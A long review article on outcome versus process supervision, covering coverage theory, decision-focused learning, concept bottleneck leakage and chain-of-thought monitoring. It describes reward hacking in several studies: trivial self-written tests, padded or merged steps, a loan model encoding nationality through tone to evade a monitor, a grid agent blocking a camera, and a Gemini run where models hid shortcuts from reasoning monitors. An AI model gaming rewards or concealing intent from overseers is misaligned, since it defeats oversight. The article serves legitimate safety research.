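The coverage assumption uses a number $C$, which is the largest ratio, across all situations and available actions, of how often the combination occurs under the new policy to how often it occurs in the data. $C$ is infinite if the new policy does something that never appears in the data. The basic method needs good coverage of every policy it might choose, while a more cautious version needs it only for the best policy.

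Suppose each of ten steps offers two options, and a coin toss decided between them in the past attempts. A policy that always takes the first option has a $C$ of 2, if earlier choices don't change the situation at later steps. Its full sequence of ten choices appears, on average, in only one attempt in 1,024. Surprisingly, under the theorem the learner only needs data that covers the individual choices, which $C$ measures, rather than the full sequence.

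The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. A reward model could overrate an early step, underrate a later one by the same amount, and still match every total. But if many different beginnings and endings pass through the same situation, the errors have to cancel in all of these combinations, so they will also nearly cancel in new combinations of familiar steps. The learner can therefore compare policies correctly even if its scores for individual steps are wrong. The road grid shows why coverage is necessary. The errors there stopped cancelling once trips included upward moves, which never appeared in training.

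Language models fit this assumption badly. When a model writes one token at a time, its situation is the entire text so far, so two attempts that differ by a single early word never reach the same situation afterwards. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole sequences. In the coin-tossing example, $C$ would rise from 2 to 1,024 for ten steps and to about $10^{30}$ for 100. The theorem would still hold, but its guarantee would be useless. Standard guarantees for step feedback depend on the same $C$, so this doesn't favour step labels. The theorem might describe language models better if what they write next depends mainly on a few intermediate results rather than on the exact wording.

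Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that with only totals as feedback, the number of attempts needed grows as $H^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The known lower limit for step feedback is $H^3$. For the compliance assistant with 12 steps, that could mean about 12 times as many attempts. But each attempt would need one label instead of 12, so the total cost of labelling could be similar if every label cost the same.

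The result is very different if the total reward isn't the sum of the rewards for each step. Many proofs and calculations are correct only if every step is, so the total is the product of step rewards that are each one or zero. Ren and Xie prove that learning from results alone can then require a number of attempts that doubles with each extra step, even with good coverage. The problem is like opening a lock with 20 two-way switches. Random settings open it about once in a million attempts, but if someone says which switches are wrong, one attempt is enough to find the right setting.

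A trained language model starts with an advantage over random guessing. If it gets each of 20 independent steps right 80% of the time, about one attempt in 87 succeeds. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, more than a third of attempts succeed. This helps explain how DeepSeek could train on answers alone.

DeepSeek's model also kept producing new attempts, whereas these theorems assume a fixed dataset. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that chooses what to try next. Under a similar coverage condition, their method needs at most about $H$ times as many attempts as a standard method with step feedback. But they also constructed two-step problems where the gap between outcome and step feedback is exponential in the number of unknown quantities that define the reward, so step feedback can help even when chains are short.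 They also found that a learner that first fits a reward model and then plans with it can get stuck and never collect useful data. It has to do both together, which is a version of the case for end-to-end training.

Monte Carlo estimation derives step scores from final answers, and Jia and colleagues show that the choice of score matters. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time after step A, and no next step can raise that rate. After step B it succeeds only 30% of the time, but the right next step would raise the rate to 100%. If each step's score is the success rate after it, A and its best next step total 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while B and its best next step total 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so training favours A. If the score is instead the change in the success rate, starting from 60%, the totals are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. These changes add up to the final success rate minus the starting one, so the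 best solution still gets the highest total.

### Which findings carry over?

Some of the optimisation findings describe a problem that any system trained on its final outcomes can have. Others depend on numerical predictions or an exact solver.

| Finding in optimisation | In language models |
|---|---|
| The final loss leaves intermediate outputs partly undetermined | Carries over in form, since different steps that lead to the same answer earn the same reward |
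| The final loss can give training no direction | Carries over in form, since a question teaches nothing if every attempt fails |
| Intermediate targets can worsen results when the model family is wrong | Carries over in form, but nobody has measured the cost |
| Intermediate targets can save data when the model family is right | Carries over in form for worked solutions, while the value of step labels depends on coverage and on how steps combine |
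| Two-stage training copes better with new constraints | A hypothesis |
| Combining both losses often works best | A hypothesis, with support from a few experiments |
| The projection formula, the guarantees for SPO+ and the exact learning rates | Do not carry over |

The hypothesis about new constraints is weaker than it may look. A two-stage road model worked on new trips because a separate solver could reuse the accurate costs it predicted. A language model has no such solver, so the network itself would have to apply familiar steps to an unfamiliar problem.

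In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect step supervision to help with this. They assume that a superficial cue, such as familiar wording, predicts the reward in training as well as real reasoning does, and that the cue is easier to learn. Training on answers then favours the cue, which fails on new problems. They also assume that a model relying on the cue can't write valid steps, so checking the steps would rule it out. Most of the conclusion is built into these assumptions, and the last one is doubtful, because a network could write valid steps while taking its answer from the cue.

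Training on results can also teach a model about steps, as Fan and colleagues found with their solution checker. They derive a lower bound on how much information the checker's written thoughts must contain about which steps are right. The bound is highest when a quick look leaves it unclear whether the solution is correct, the checker's verdicts are accurate, and the correctness of the steps determines the outcome. For example, if a quick look leaves the odds at 50–50, the checker is wrong 10% of the time, and the steps fully determine the outcome, its thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

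The bound cannot exceed one bit, because the verdict is either right or wrong. Identifying the first mistake among 20 steps, or saying that there is none, can take more than four bits. The checker therefore finds mistakes much better than the theorem guarantees, probably in large part because of what the model had learned before this training.

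## What happens when the final objective is wrong?

Suppose a planner must choose between two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes and has no accident risk. Route B takes 8 minutes, but the designers consider its accident risk as bad as 5 extra minutes. That makes B equivalent to 13 minutes, so they prefer A. But the final loss they wrote counts only minutes. A planner trained end to end on that loss chooses B, and so does a two-stage planner that compares predicted minutes.

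As with the missing toll, the two methods differ only once somebody notices the mistake. If the road records included accidents, the two-stage model may have learned to predict risk as well as time. Its developers can then add the two predictions, and the planner compares 10 with 13 and picks A without retraining. They can also change how much weight risk gets. Route A is better as long as risk has more than 0.4 of its original weight, and the same predictions give the right choice above or below that threshold.

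Training did not push the end-to-end model to learn the risks, because they never affected its loss. It may not have learned the times either, because predicting 20 minutes for A and 2 for B would have led to the same choice. If the developers obtain the true risks from elsewhere and add them, the planner compares 20 for A with 7 for B and still picks B.

This repair works only if someone made risk an intermediate target before knowing that the objective would have to include it. If the records contain only times, both planners need new data, although the two-stage planner can keep its model of times. Intermediate targets make the error easier to repair, but they don't prevent it. ARMMAN's two networks could have had a similar error, since both used listening as a stand-in for health.

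### Fitting noise in the right objective

Training can also go wrong even when the final loss measures the right thing. Designers want low regret on future days, but training can only measure regret on recorded days. *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, 2023) examines the gap between the two.

Suppose one route always takes 10 minutes, and five others each take either 7 or 15 minutes, with equal probability and independently of one another. Each of the five averages 11 minutes, so the fixed route is the best choice for a traveller who can't tell in advance which will be fast. But on about 97% of days, at least one of the five takes only 7 minutes. Regret compares each day's choice with the best choice in hindsight, so on those days the standard is a route that is worse on average. A flexible model trained on few records could learn to pick the fastest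 route for each recorded day and have zero regret in training. If what it learned doesn't predict which routes will be fast on new days, its choices will then average about 11 minutes.

Unlike a mistake in the objective, this noise averages out with enough data. Schutte and colleagues point out that the predictor with the lowest average regret over unlimited records also has the lowest expected regret. With limited records, training tends to favour options whose costs vary a lot, because they come out best more often.

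Training on regret can also fail to teach a model the value of options that were never the best choice in the training data. In another of the paper's examples, the owner of a coffee stand decides each day whether to turn a batch of chocolate into hot chocolate, cookies or ice cream. Suppose, for illustration, that at $T$ degrees hot chocolate earns $90-2T$, ice cream earns $10+2T$ and cookies always earn 60. Cookies are then the best choice between 15 and 25 degrees. If the data cover only days at 5, 10, 30 and 35 degrees, cookies are never the best choice in the data. A model that predicts 40 for cookies has zero regret on all four days, but at 20 degrees it leads the owner to choose something that earns 50 instead of 60. Least squares would have learned the correct value from the same data. In Schutte and colleagues' version of the example, however, least squares also leads to poor choices.

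They propose three losses that depend less on a single day's costs:

- The first compares the model's decision with one that would hold up well if the recorded costs were wrong by a limited percentage.
- The second compares it with several of the best decisions, not only the very best.
- The third averages the regret over the most similar days in the records.

Averaging is the most direct way to deal with the noise. A given variable route has a 50% chance of beating the fixed route on any one day, but only about an 11% chance of beating it on average over 25 similar days. Averaging brings back something close to an intermediate target, because it amounts to estimating how each route normally performs under those conditions.

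Schutte and colleagues tested the losses with SPO+ and with a method based on random noise. The losses generally reduced regret on new data across three problems and did not increase the computing time for each pass through the training data.

### Systems that can change what gets measured

A system that acts in the world can sometimes raise its score by influencing the measurement, and training then makes that behaviour more common. The planner's choice of route B is not an example of this, because it doesn't affect how anyone measures travel time.

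Early examples of reward hacking came mostly from games and simulations. In 2016, OpenAI researchers described a boat in a racing game that they had trained to score points. It went in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reviews this early research and later work on language models. In one of the later studies, as Gao and colleagues trained models harder against a learned reward model, performance by a more reliable standard first improved and then declined.

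More recent experiments have measured how often language models learn to do this. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports on models trained to write code in an environment where the automatic checker can disagree with the true standard. Models from three families, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ended training with hack rates of 45% to 50%. Visible hacking appeared only once tests also showed that a model had learned to predict what the checker would accept. These rates come from an environment built to study hacking, so they don't show how often models hack in ordinary use.

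A correct answer can also hide a method that the designers didn't want. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that solve difficult science problems by guessing an answer and checking that it fits, without deriving it. The paper conjectures that training on final answers encourages this, because a successful guess earns full reward and giving up earns nothing. It does not test the conjecture by training models with and without such rewards.

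### Step scores can be gamed too

Scoring the steps does not remove this problem, because a learned scorer is also an imperfect measure. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a process reward model that gave a score of 0.973 to a step containing the constraint $5 \le x \le -5$, which no number satisfies. The system then selected a wrong answer. It was only choosing among finished solutions.

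*ScalePRM* (2025) describes three ways in which solvers exploited learned rewards during training:

- *Adding an easier problem.* The solver appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model judged that one instead and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the test questions fell almost to zero.
- *Padding.* One version of the reward gave 40% of the weight to the average step score. If three steps out of four are correct, the average is 75%. Splitting the correct work into 19 small steps raises it to 95%, with the same mistake still there.
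- *Merging steps.* Another version divided the reward for each step by the number of steps. A correct step in a five-step solution earned 0.2, but a whole solution written as one step could earn 1. The solver learned to write everything as a single step.

The last two cases show that small details of the formula can push training in opposite directions. *Stop Summation* reports a similar collapse into one long step, caused by comparing solutions in a way that penalised those with more steps. Adding answer checks had reduced reward hacking in the same project, but when the researchers doubled the weight on step scores, training still collapsed, at step 365, and accuracy fell sharply.

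Models trained to criticise answers can exploit step rewards as well. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. At first, the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. They then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

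These may not be isolated cases. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites several studies in which solvers added correct but unnecessary steps, or used very few steps, without getting more answers right.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proposes a more systematic defence. One model changes correct steps into incorrect ones that are hard to detect, and the process reward model learns to catch them. This should make the process reward model harder to fool, but only with the kinds of error that the first model produces.

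In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen and colleagues argue that an imperfect step scorer can still block shortcuts if its blind spots differ from the solver's. That is plausible at the start of training, but a solver trained on the scores gets a higher score whenever it happens to find one of the scorer's blind spots, so training tends to make the solver's blind spots match the scorer's.

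### Rewarding one step at a time

The developers in these examples noticed the problem and changed the reward, which Farquhar and colleagues call patching. Patching depends on people being able to recognise bad behaviour when they see it. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method, MONA, for cases where people can't.

Reward hacking can be *single-step* or *multi-step*. In single-step hacking, one bad action earns a high reward. In multi-step hacking, the reward depends on at least two actions that only work together. For example, an agent might weaken a test and then pass it. Each action can look harmless by itself, so scoring each one separately may not reveal the plan.

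Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. Ignoring discounts for delay, it trains action $i$ to increase

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

where $T$ is the last step. MONA replaces this with

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is the overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer gives this approval without using the action's observed effects. The software then adjusts the agent as if that action were a complete task, and does the same for the next action.

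The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each action looks worthwhile to the overseer. Training doesn't reward it for setting up a later trick that the overseer didn't foresee.

#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the tests had a tenth the weight of the reward for the program.

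Suppose a set of ten varied tests and a set of ten trivial ones both get full marks, worth 0.1, and the program would pass 70% of the varied tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the varied set with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the trivial set with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both sets with 0.1, so writing trivial tests has no advantage.

The model learned the trick under ordinary training. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA used the same feedback and gave the model no extra reason to write varied tests. The model already tended to write reasonable tests, and MONA didn't train it to stop.

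In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Each correct decision scored 1 and each wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

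With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply, confirming that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

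The monitor gave feedback on the first step in both cases, so step feedback alone did not prevent the hack. It probably didn't cause the concealment either, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still used tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. Other experiments have tested penalties on written reasoning more directly.

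The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. The agent can use one box to block the camera and then push both into the hole for twice the reward. For MONA, the approval came from calculating how well a policy that behaved as intended could do from each position. Heath gives the final rates from the published data and adds a trial in which the overseer was itself a learned model:

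| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and it usually failed at the task. It may not have learned enough to find the hack.

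#### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried generating the approval automatically. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the score for that decision served as the approval. The hack came back because the summary's tone also affected the frozen model's decisions, and the trained model learned to exploit this.

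Using a better-informed forecaster can cause the same problem. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will score. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying why. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decrease as approval depends more on results. In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the final reward and works backwards from it, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

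MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The overseer has to catch this when evaluating that step, so each step must be small enough to judge reliably.

#### What MONA costs

MONA usually earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training. In the loan experiment, the whole difference came from a hack, so the lower reward was an improvement. In other tasks, some of the difference could come from good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to strong players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who agreed with those players would have rated the move poorly.

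They prove that this cost is limited under ideal conditions. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn, an agent that always picks the highest-rated action does at least as well as the expert, because it could always have copied the expert's choice. But the theorem requires accurate ratings of every available action, including those the expert would never take.

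Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think people can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They developed it for future systems whose plans people might not be able to judge.

### Should people supervise steps or specify better outcomes?

Stuhlmüller and Byun made a broader case for supervising process in their essay for Ought. They argued first that it could make AI useful for more tasks. Outcomes are easy to measure when the task is keeping people watching videos, but not when it is predicting a policy's effects over 30 years. If developers can only train on outcomes, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback. Supervising the steps could help it with slower tasks, if people can break the work into parts they know how to judge.

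Stuhlmüller and Byun's second argument concerns safety. Measures of success don't fully separate good results from results that only look good. As systems become more capable, they may find it easier to raise the measure by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that a system made of parts with clear roles is less likely to do this, because developers judge each part by how well it performs its own role.

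They also worry that outcome-based training is hard to reverse. Developers can start with readable parts and then train the whole system to improve an overall score, but the parts may then lose their meaning. They say this extra training could "almost always" improve performance on any single measure. That is too strong as a general claim, since two-stage training gave better decisions in Hu and colleagues' trader example when the model had the right form. But developers will be under pressure to use end-to-end training where it does improve the score.

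Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that an advanced process-based system would reject changes that made its parts less readable. A commenter on their essay asked why the people running the system would keep such a rule if it limited performance, and thought reuse was a more likely reason to keep the parts separate. For example, a company could use one vision network in many robots instead of training a new system for each. The road-grid experiments support a similar point, because accurate road costs remained useful for new trips.

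Ivan Vendrov objects that complex process-based systems may not be easier to understand than systems trained on outcomes. He argues that he can probably predict the behaviour of a system trained to achieve a known outcome better than that of thousands of lines of human-written code. It may also be easier to search automatically for inputs that make a trained system fail. He therefore thinks limited human effort could better go into specifying the outcome more accurately than into designing and checking the steps.

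The route example supports part of this. The planner chose B because the designers left risk out of the objective, and correcting the objective was the right fix. Vendrov's approach makes most sense when people can state and measure what they want, as in chess, and is harder to apply when they can't list everything that matters. Even people who know the objective can't always predict how a system will pursue it. Someone who knew the loan model's reward might have predicted that the model would use nationality, but probably not that it would do so through tone.

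#### Which part of the method does the work?

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes tries to identify what makes the version of process-based supervision he attributes to Karnofsky, which he later noted is also called MONA, safer. The AI is isolated while it thinks, people judge its proposals in advance, and training adjusts only the thinking since the previous proposal. Training therefore can't reward the AI for what happens after it acts. Suppose an AI gains a little unauthorised influence, and this helps it succeed without anyone noticing. Training on the result would make such behaviour more likely, and over time the AI could become bolder and more skilled at it. Byrnes agrees that the method solves this problem.

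He thinks it leaves a harder problem unsolved. To make good proposals, an AI must learn to plan, invent strategies and predict how its overseers will react. It could also acquire its own goals that extend beyond the next proposal. As long as those goals lead to proposals that people like, training doesn't select against them. The AI could then first act on them when it is too late to correct it. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't do it.

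Byrnes's main objection is the loss of capability. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be exactly the right question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the whole project can't easily tell. Because the AI optimises only for the rating, the overseer must be able to rate the useful question above thousands of similar ones that would achieve nothing, not just see that it is reasonable, and that could require repeating much of the work.

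Training can also go wrong when the AI has to gather information. Suppose it proposes spending $225 on a laser-safety standard because it is unsure about one of the rules. The overseer can't see whether the AI is really unsure, so training favours requests that look sensible to the overseer, whether or not they would resolve the AI's uncertainty.

Byrnes expects these drawbacks to be very severe for advanced AI, perhaps severe enough to prevent it from doing anything important. He warns that his view assumes a future system that learns a model of the world and plans with it through reinforcement learning, and that it may not apply to language models. He disagrees with Farquhar and colleagues partly about whether an overseer could give ratings close to those in their theorem. Their experiments can't settle this, because the language-model tasks had only two steps and the grid-world approval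 came from a calculation. A better test would be a long project in which the agent learns things its overseer doesn't know.

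## Do intermediate outputs let people oversee the system?

The overseer in Byrnes's laser example can't see whether the AI is really unsure about a rule. A readable intermediate output gives an overseer more information, which can be used in three ways. Suppose software grades arthritis from knee X-rays and lists the features it finds. A radiologist can *check* the list, and distrust the grade if the list includes a bone spur that isn't there. She can *correct* the list by deleting the spur, and the software then recalculates the grade. Or she can use the list to *infer why* the software graded the knee as severe.

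All three uses require the output to be accurate and the result to depend on it. A predictor trained only on decisions can be inaccurate because the final loss leaves part of its predictions undetermined. The investor's model could predict costs of 17 and 15 when both were really 4, with a regret of only 1. Someone who corrected the first cost to 4 but left the second at 15 would raise the regret to about 30. The chess model that learned only from the quality of its moves met neither requirement, since its win estimates were far off and it usually played a move other than the one it had rated highest.

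### Answering through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models are an attempt to meet both conditions by design. In the X-ray model that Koh and colleagues built, the network that grades the knee sees only the ten concepts that another network predicts. There are three ways to train the pair:

- *Independent.* The first network learns to predict the concepts from the X-rays, and the second learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' own records of the concepts. The two networks meet only when the system is in use.
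- *Sequential.* The first network learns in the same way. The second then learns from the first one's predictions, including its mistakes.
- *Joint.* Both networks learn together from the weighted sum of the two losses.

The first two are forms of two-stage training. The X-ray figures in the table are root-mean-square errors on grades from 0 to 3. The end-to-end network has no concept outputs, so Koh and colleagues searched its internal values for the combinations that best predicted each concept.

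| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Wrong bird species | Wrong species, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

For the last column, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network had learned to rely on the background. The concept models relied on it less, probably because many species share a feature such as black wings, so the network sees that feature against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help.

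Concepts can also save data. On the X-rays, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the examples to match the end-to-end one. For a simple linear version with $d$ input features and $k$ concepts, Koh and colleagues prove that with many examples

$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent}}{\text{excess error, end-to-end}} \;\le\; \frac{k/d+r}{1+r}$$

Here $r$ is the noise variance of the concept labels divided by that of the final labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and an $r$ of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.1. The proof assumes that the concepts contain all the information about the answer that is in the features.

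Among the bird classifiers in the study that used concepts, the most accurate had an error of 16.2%. It predicted the concepts and the species in parallel from the same internal values. People can't correct its species prediction by editing a concept, because that prediction isn't computed from the concepts.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist correcting the model by replacing predicted concepts with recorded ones. Replacing two of the ten cut the error on the X-ray grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model did best, although it had been slightly worse than the other two without corrections. Its second network had been trained on true values, so the corrections matched its training input, whereas the second networks in the other two models had adapted to the first network's mistakes.

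As with the investor's corrections, putting in the true concept values made the result worse, slightly increasing the error in a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight.

Accurate concepts don't guarantee that corrections will help. When a linear formula replaced the second network, corrections helped less, even though the concepts and grades were about as accurate before any corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. A developer who wants staff to correct a system therefore has to test corrections directly.

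Making corrections easier can also reduce accuracy. The second stage of the joint bird model normally takes raw scores as input, and no raw score obviously means "definitely black wings". Using probabilities instead solved that problem and made corrections work better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The simulated bird expert also never made a mistake, so corrections from a real expert would probably help less.

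### Leakage

A predicted concept *leaks* when it carries information that its name doesn't describe. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. A model had to tell whether an image of a handwritten digit showed an odd or even number, using only two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so the concepts should have allowed only 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

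The model correctly classified 69% of the digits as odd or even. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the two networks sequentially, and the first was never trained on the odd-or-even labels, so joint training couldn't be the cause. The leak occurred because the first network gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the first network might give the 9 a 2% chance of being a 4 and the 0 a far smaller one. Both figures mean "not a 4", but the second network can learn that the higher one tends to go with odd digits.

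Someone reading this model would conclude that knowing whether a digit is a 4 helps to decide whether it is odd, even though the dataset contains no 4s. The equivalent mistake in a hospital would be to conclude that tremors strongly indicate a disease because the *predicted probability* of tremors does.

Ordinary testing tends to miss leakage, where a concept encodes information beyond what its label describes. Leakage doesn't lower accuracy on the task, and the concept itself can still be accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classified the person in a photograph as male partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

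*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective. A representation is *sufficient* if it keeps all the information about a concept and *minimal* if it keeps nothing else. The usual concept loss rewards sufficiency but does not enforce minimality.

Rounding every prediction to yes or no would have stopped the leak in the digits experiment, since every answer would have been no. But rounding does not always prevent leaks. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a good deal of information about an image.

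### Concept models in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers in this field want to get rid of leakage, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of it is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales can either leak or perform badly.

Mahinpei and colleagues had built a clear example of this. Three independent yes-or-no facts determined the label, which was positive if at least two of them were true, but the model had concepts for only two. Anyone who knew only those two facts could predict the label correctly at most 75% of the time. The jointly trained model separated positive from negative cases almost perfectly by encoding information about the third fact in the concepts for the other two.

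Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. He proposes to achieve this by training the model to do well on the task when all its concepts are set to their true values. This helps a radiologist who wants to correct a concept, but it is less helpful to one who wants to know why the model chose a grade, because some of the reason is still in information that no named concept describes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its answer either if its list of concepts is incomplete. That is true, but such a model at least bases its answer only on the concepts it shows.

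A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model by how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the label than the true concepts did. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a type called ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Nothing leaked through the concepts because the model wasn't using them. (These scores come from a single training run of each model.)

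*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) tests for leakage more directly. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels had nothing to do with the pictures, and retrained each model. A model that can still classify images after that must be using information other than the concepts. Their new model showed no sign of leakage in this test or in a second one that supplied the true concepts. An older type of model that learns without hand-labelled concepts leaked strongly. So leakage is avoidable, at least on image tasks with complete concept labels.

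Language models are a harder case, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in ordinary text. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as part of a language model's design. The largest attempt described so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe it in detail in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

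Software first extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. An annotating model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. The concept module sits between the main network and the layer that picks the next words. It adds up contributions, so each candidate word's score splits exactly into amounts due to particular concepts plus a remainder. People can also turn a concept up or down and see the output change.

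Madsen and colleagues trained families of models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module made the models slightly worse, but the difference did not grow with scale, and larger models sent more of their predictions through the concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The controlled comparison is better evidence of how much the concepts reduce performance, because Steerling-8B's gap also reflects its smaller amount of training.

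The remainder is the weak point for oversight because its contents are unnamed, even when an exact sum shows how much each part contributed. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one precaution, which is to train the remainder so that nobody can recover the named concepts from it. This keeps a concept from operating in both the named part and the remainder, but it can't reveal what else the remainder contains.

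### Written reasoning

Most language models have no such module, and overseers instead read the reasoning the model writes before its answer. This reasoning is much easier to read than 33,000 numbers. But the model can answer without it, so the reasoning may not affect the answer at all.

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied a lot from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserted errors, and links the variation to task difficulty. This makes sense, because a model that can answer an easy question immediately doesn't have to use the reasoning it writes.

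The reasoning can also leave out a factor that influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a study in which testers added a hint about the answer to the question. When reasoning models relied on the hint, their reasoning mentioned this less than 20% of the time.

Checking for misconduct does not require a full explanation. A monitor, usually a second language model, looks for signs of intended misbehaviour in the first model's reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this as one safeguard among several. They accept that it will miss some misbehaviour, and warn that ordinary development decisions could make the reasoning less informative. A harmful plan that takes many steps to work out is more likely to show up in the text than a hint the model can use with little reasoning.

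### A Gemini run that penalised the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened in a small run when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

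During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the 26% rise reflects their number. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while open ones fell from 89 to 80. The terms declined much faster than the open shortcuts, presumably because the model used fewer of them even where it still disclosed what it was doing. Anyone who judged the run by counting those terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter.

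In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the frequency of the terms stayed about the same throughout. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, though the comparison involves only two small runs. OpenAI had earlier reported that models can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave if training acts directly on their reasoning.

### Rewarding correct steps and penalising disclosure

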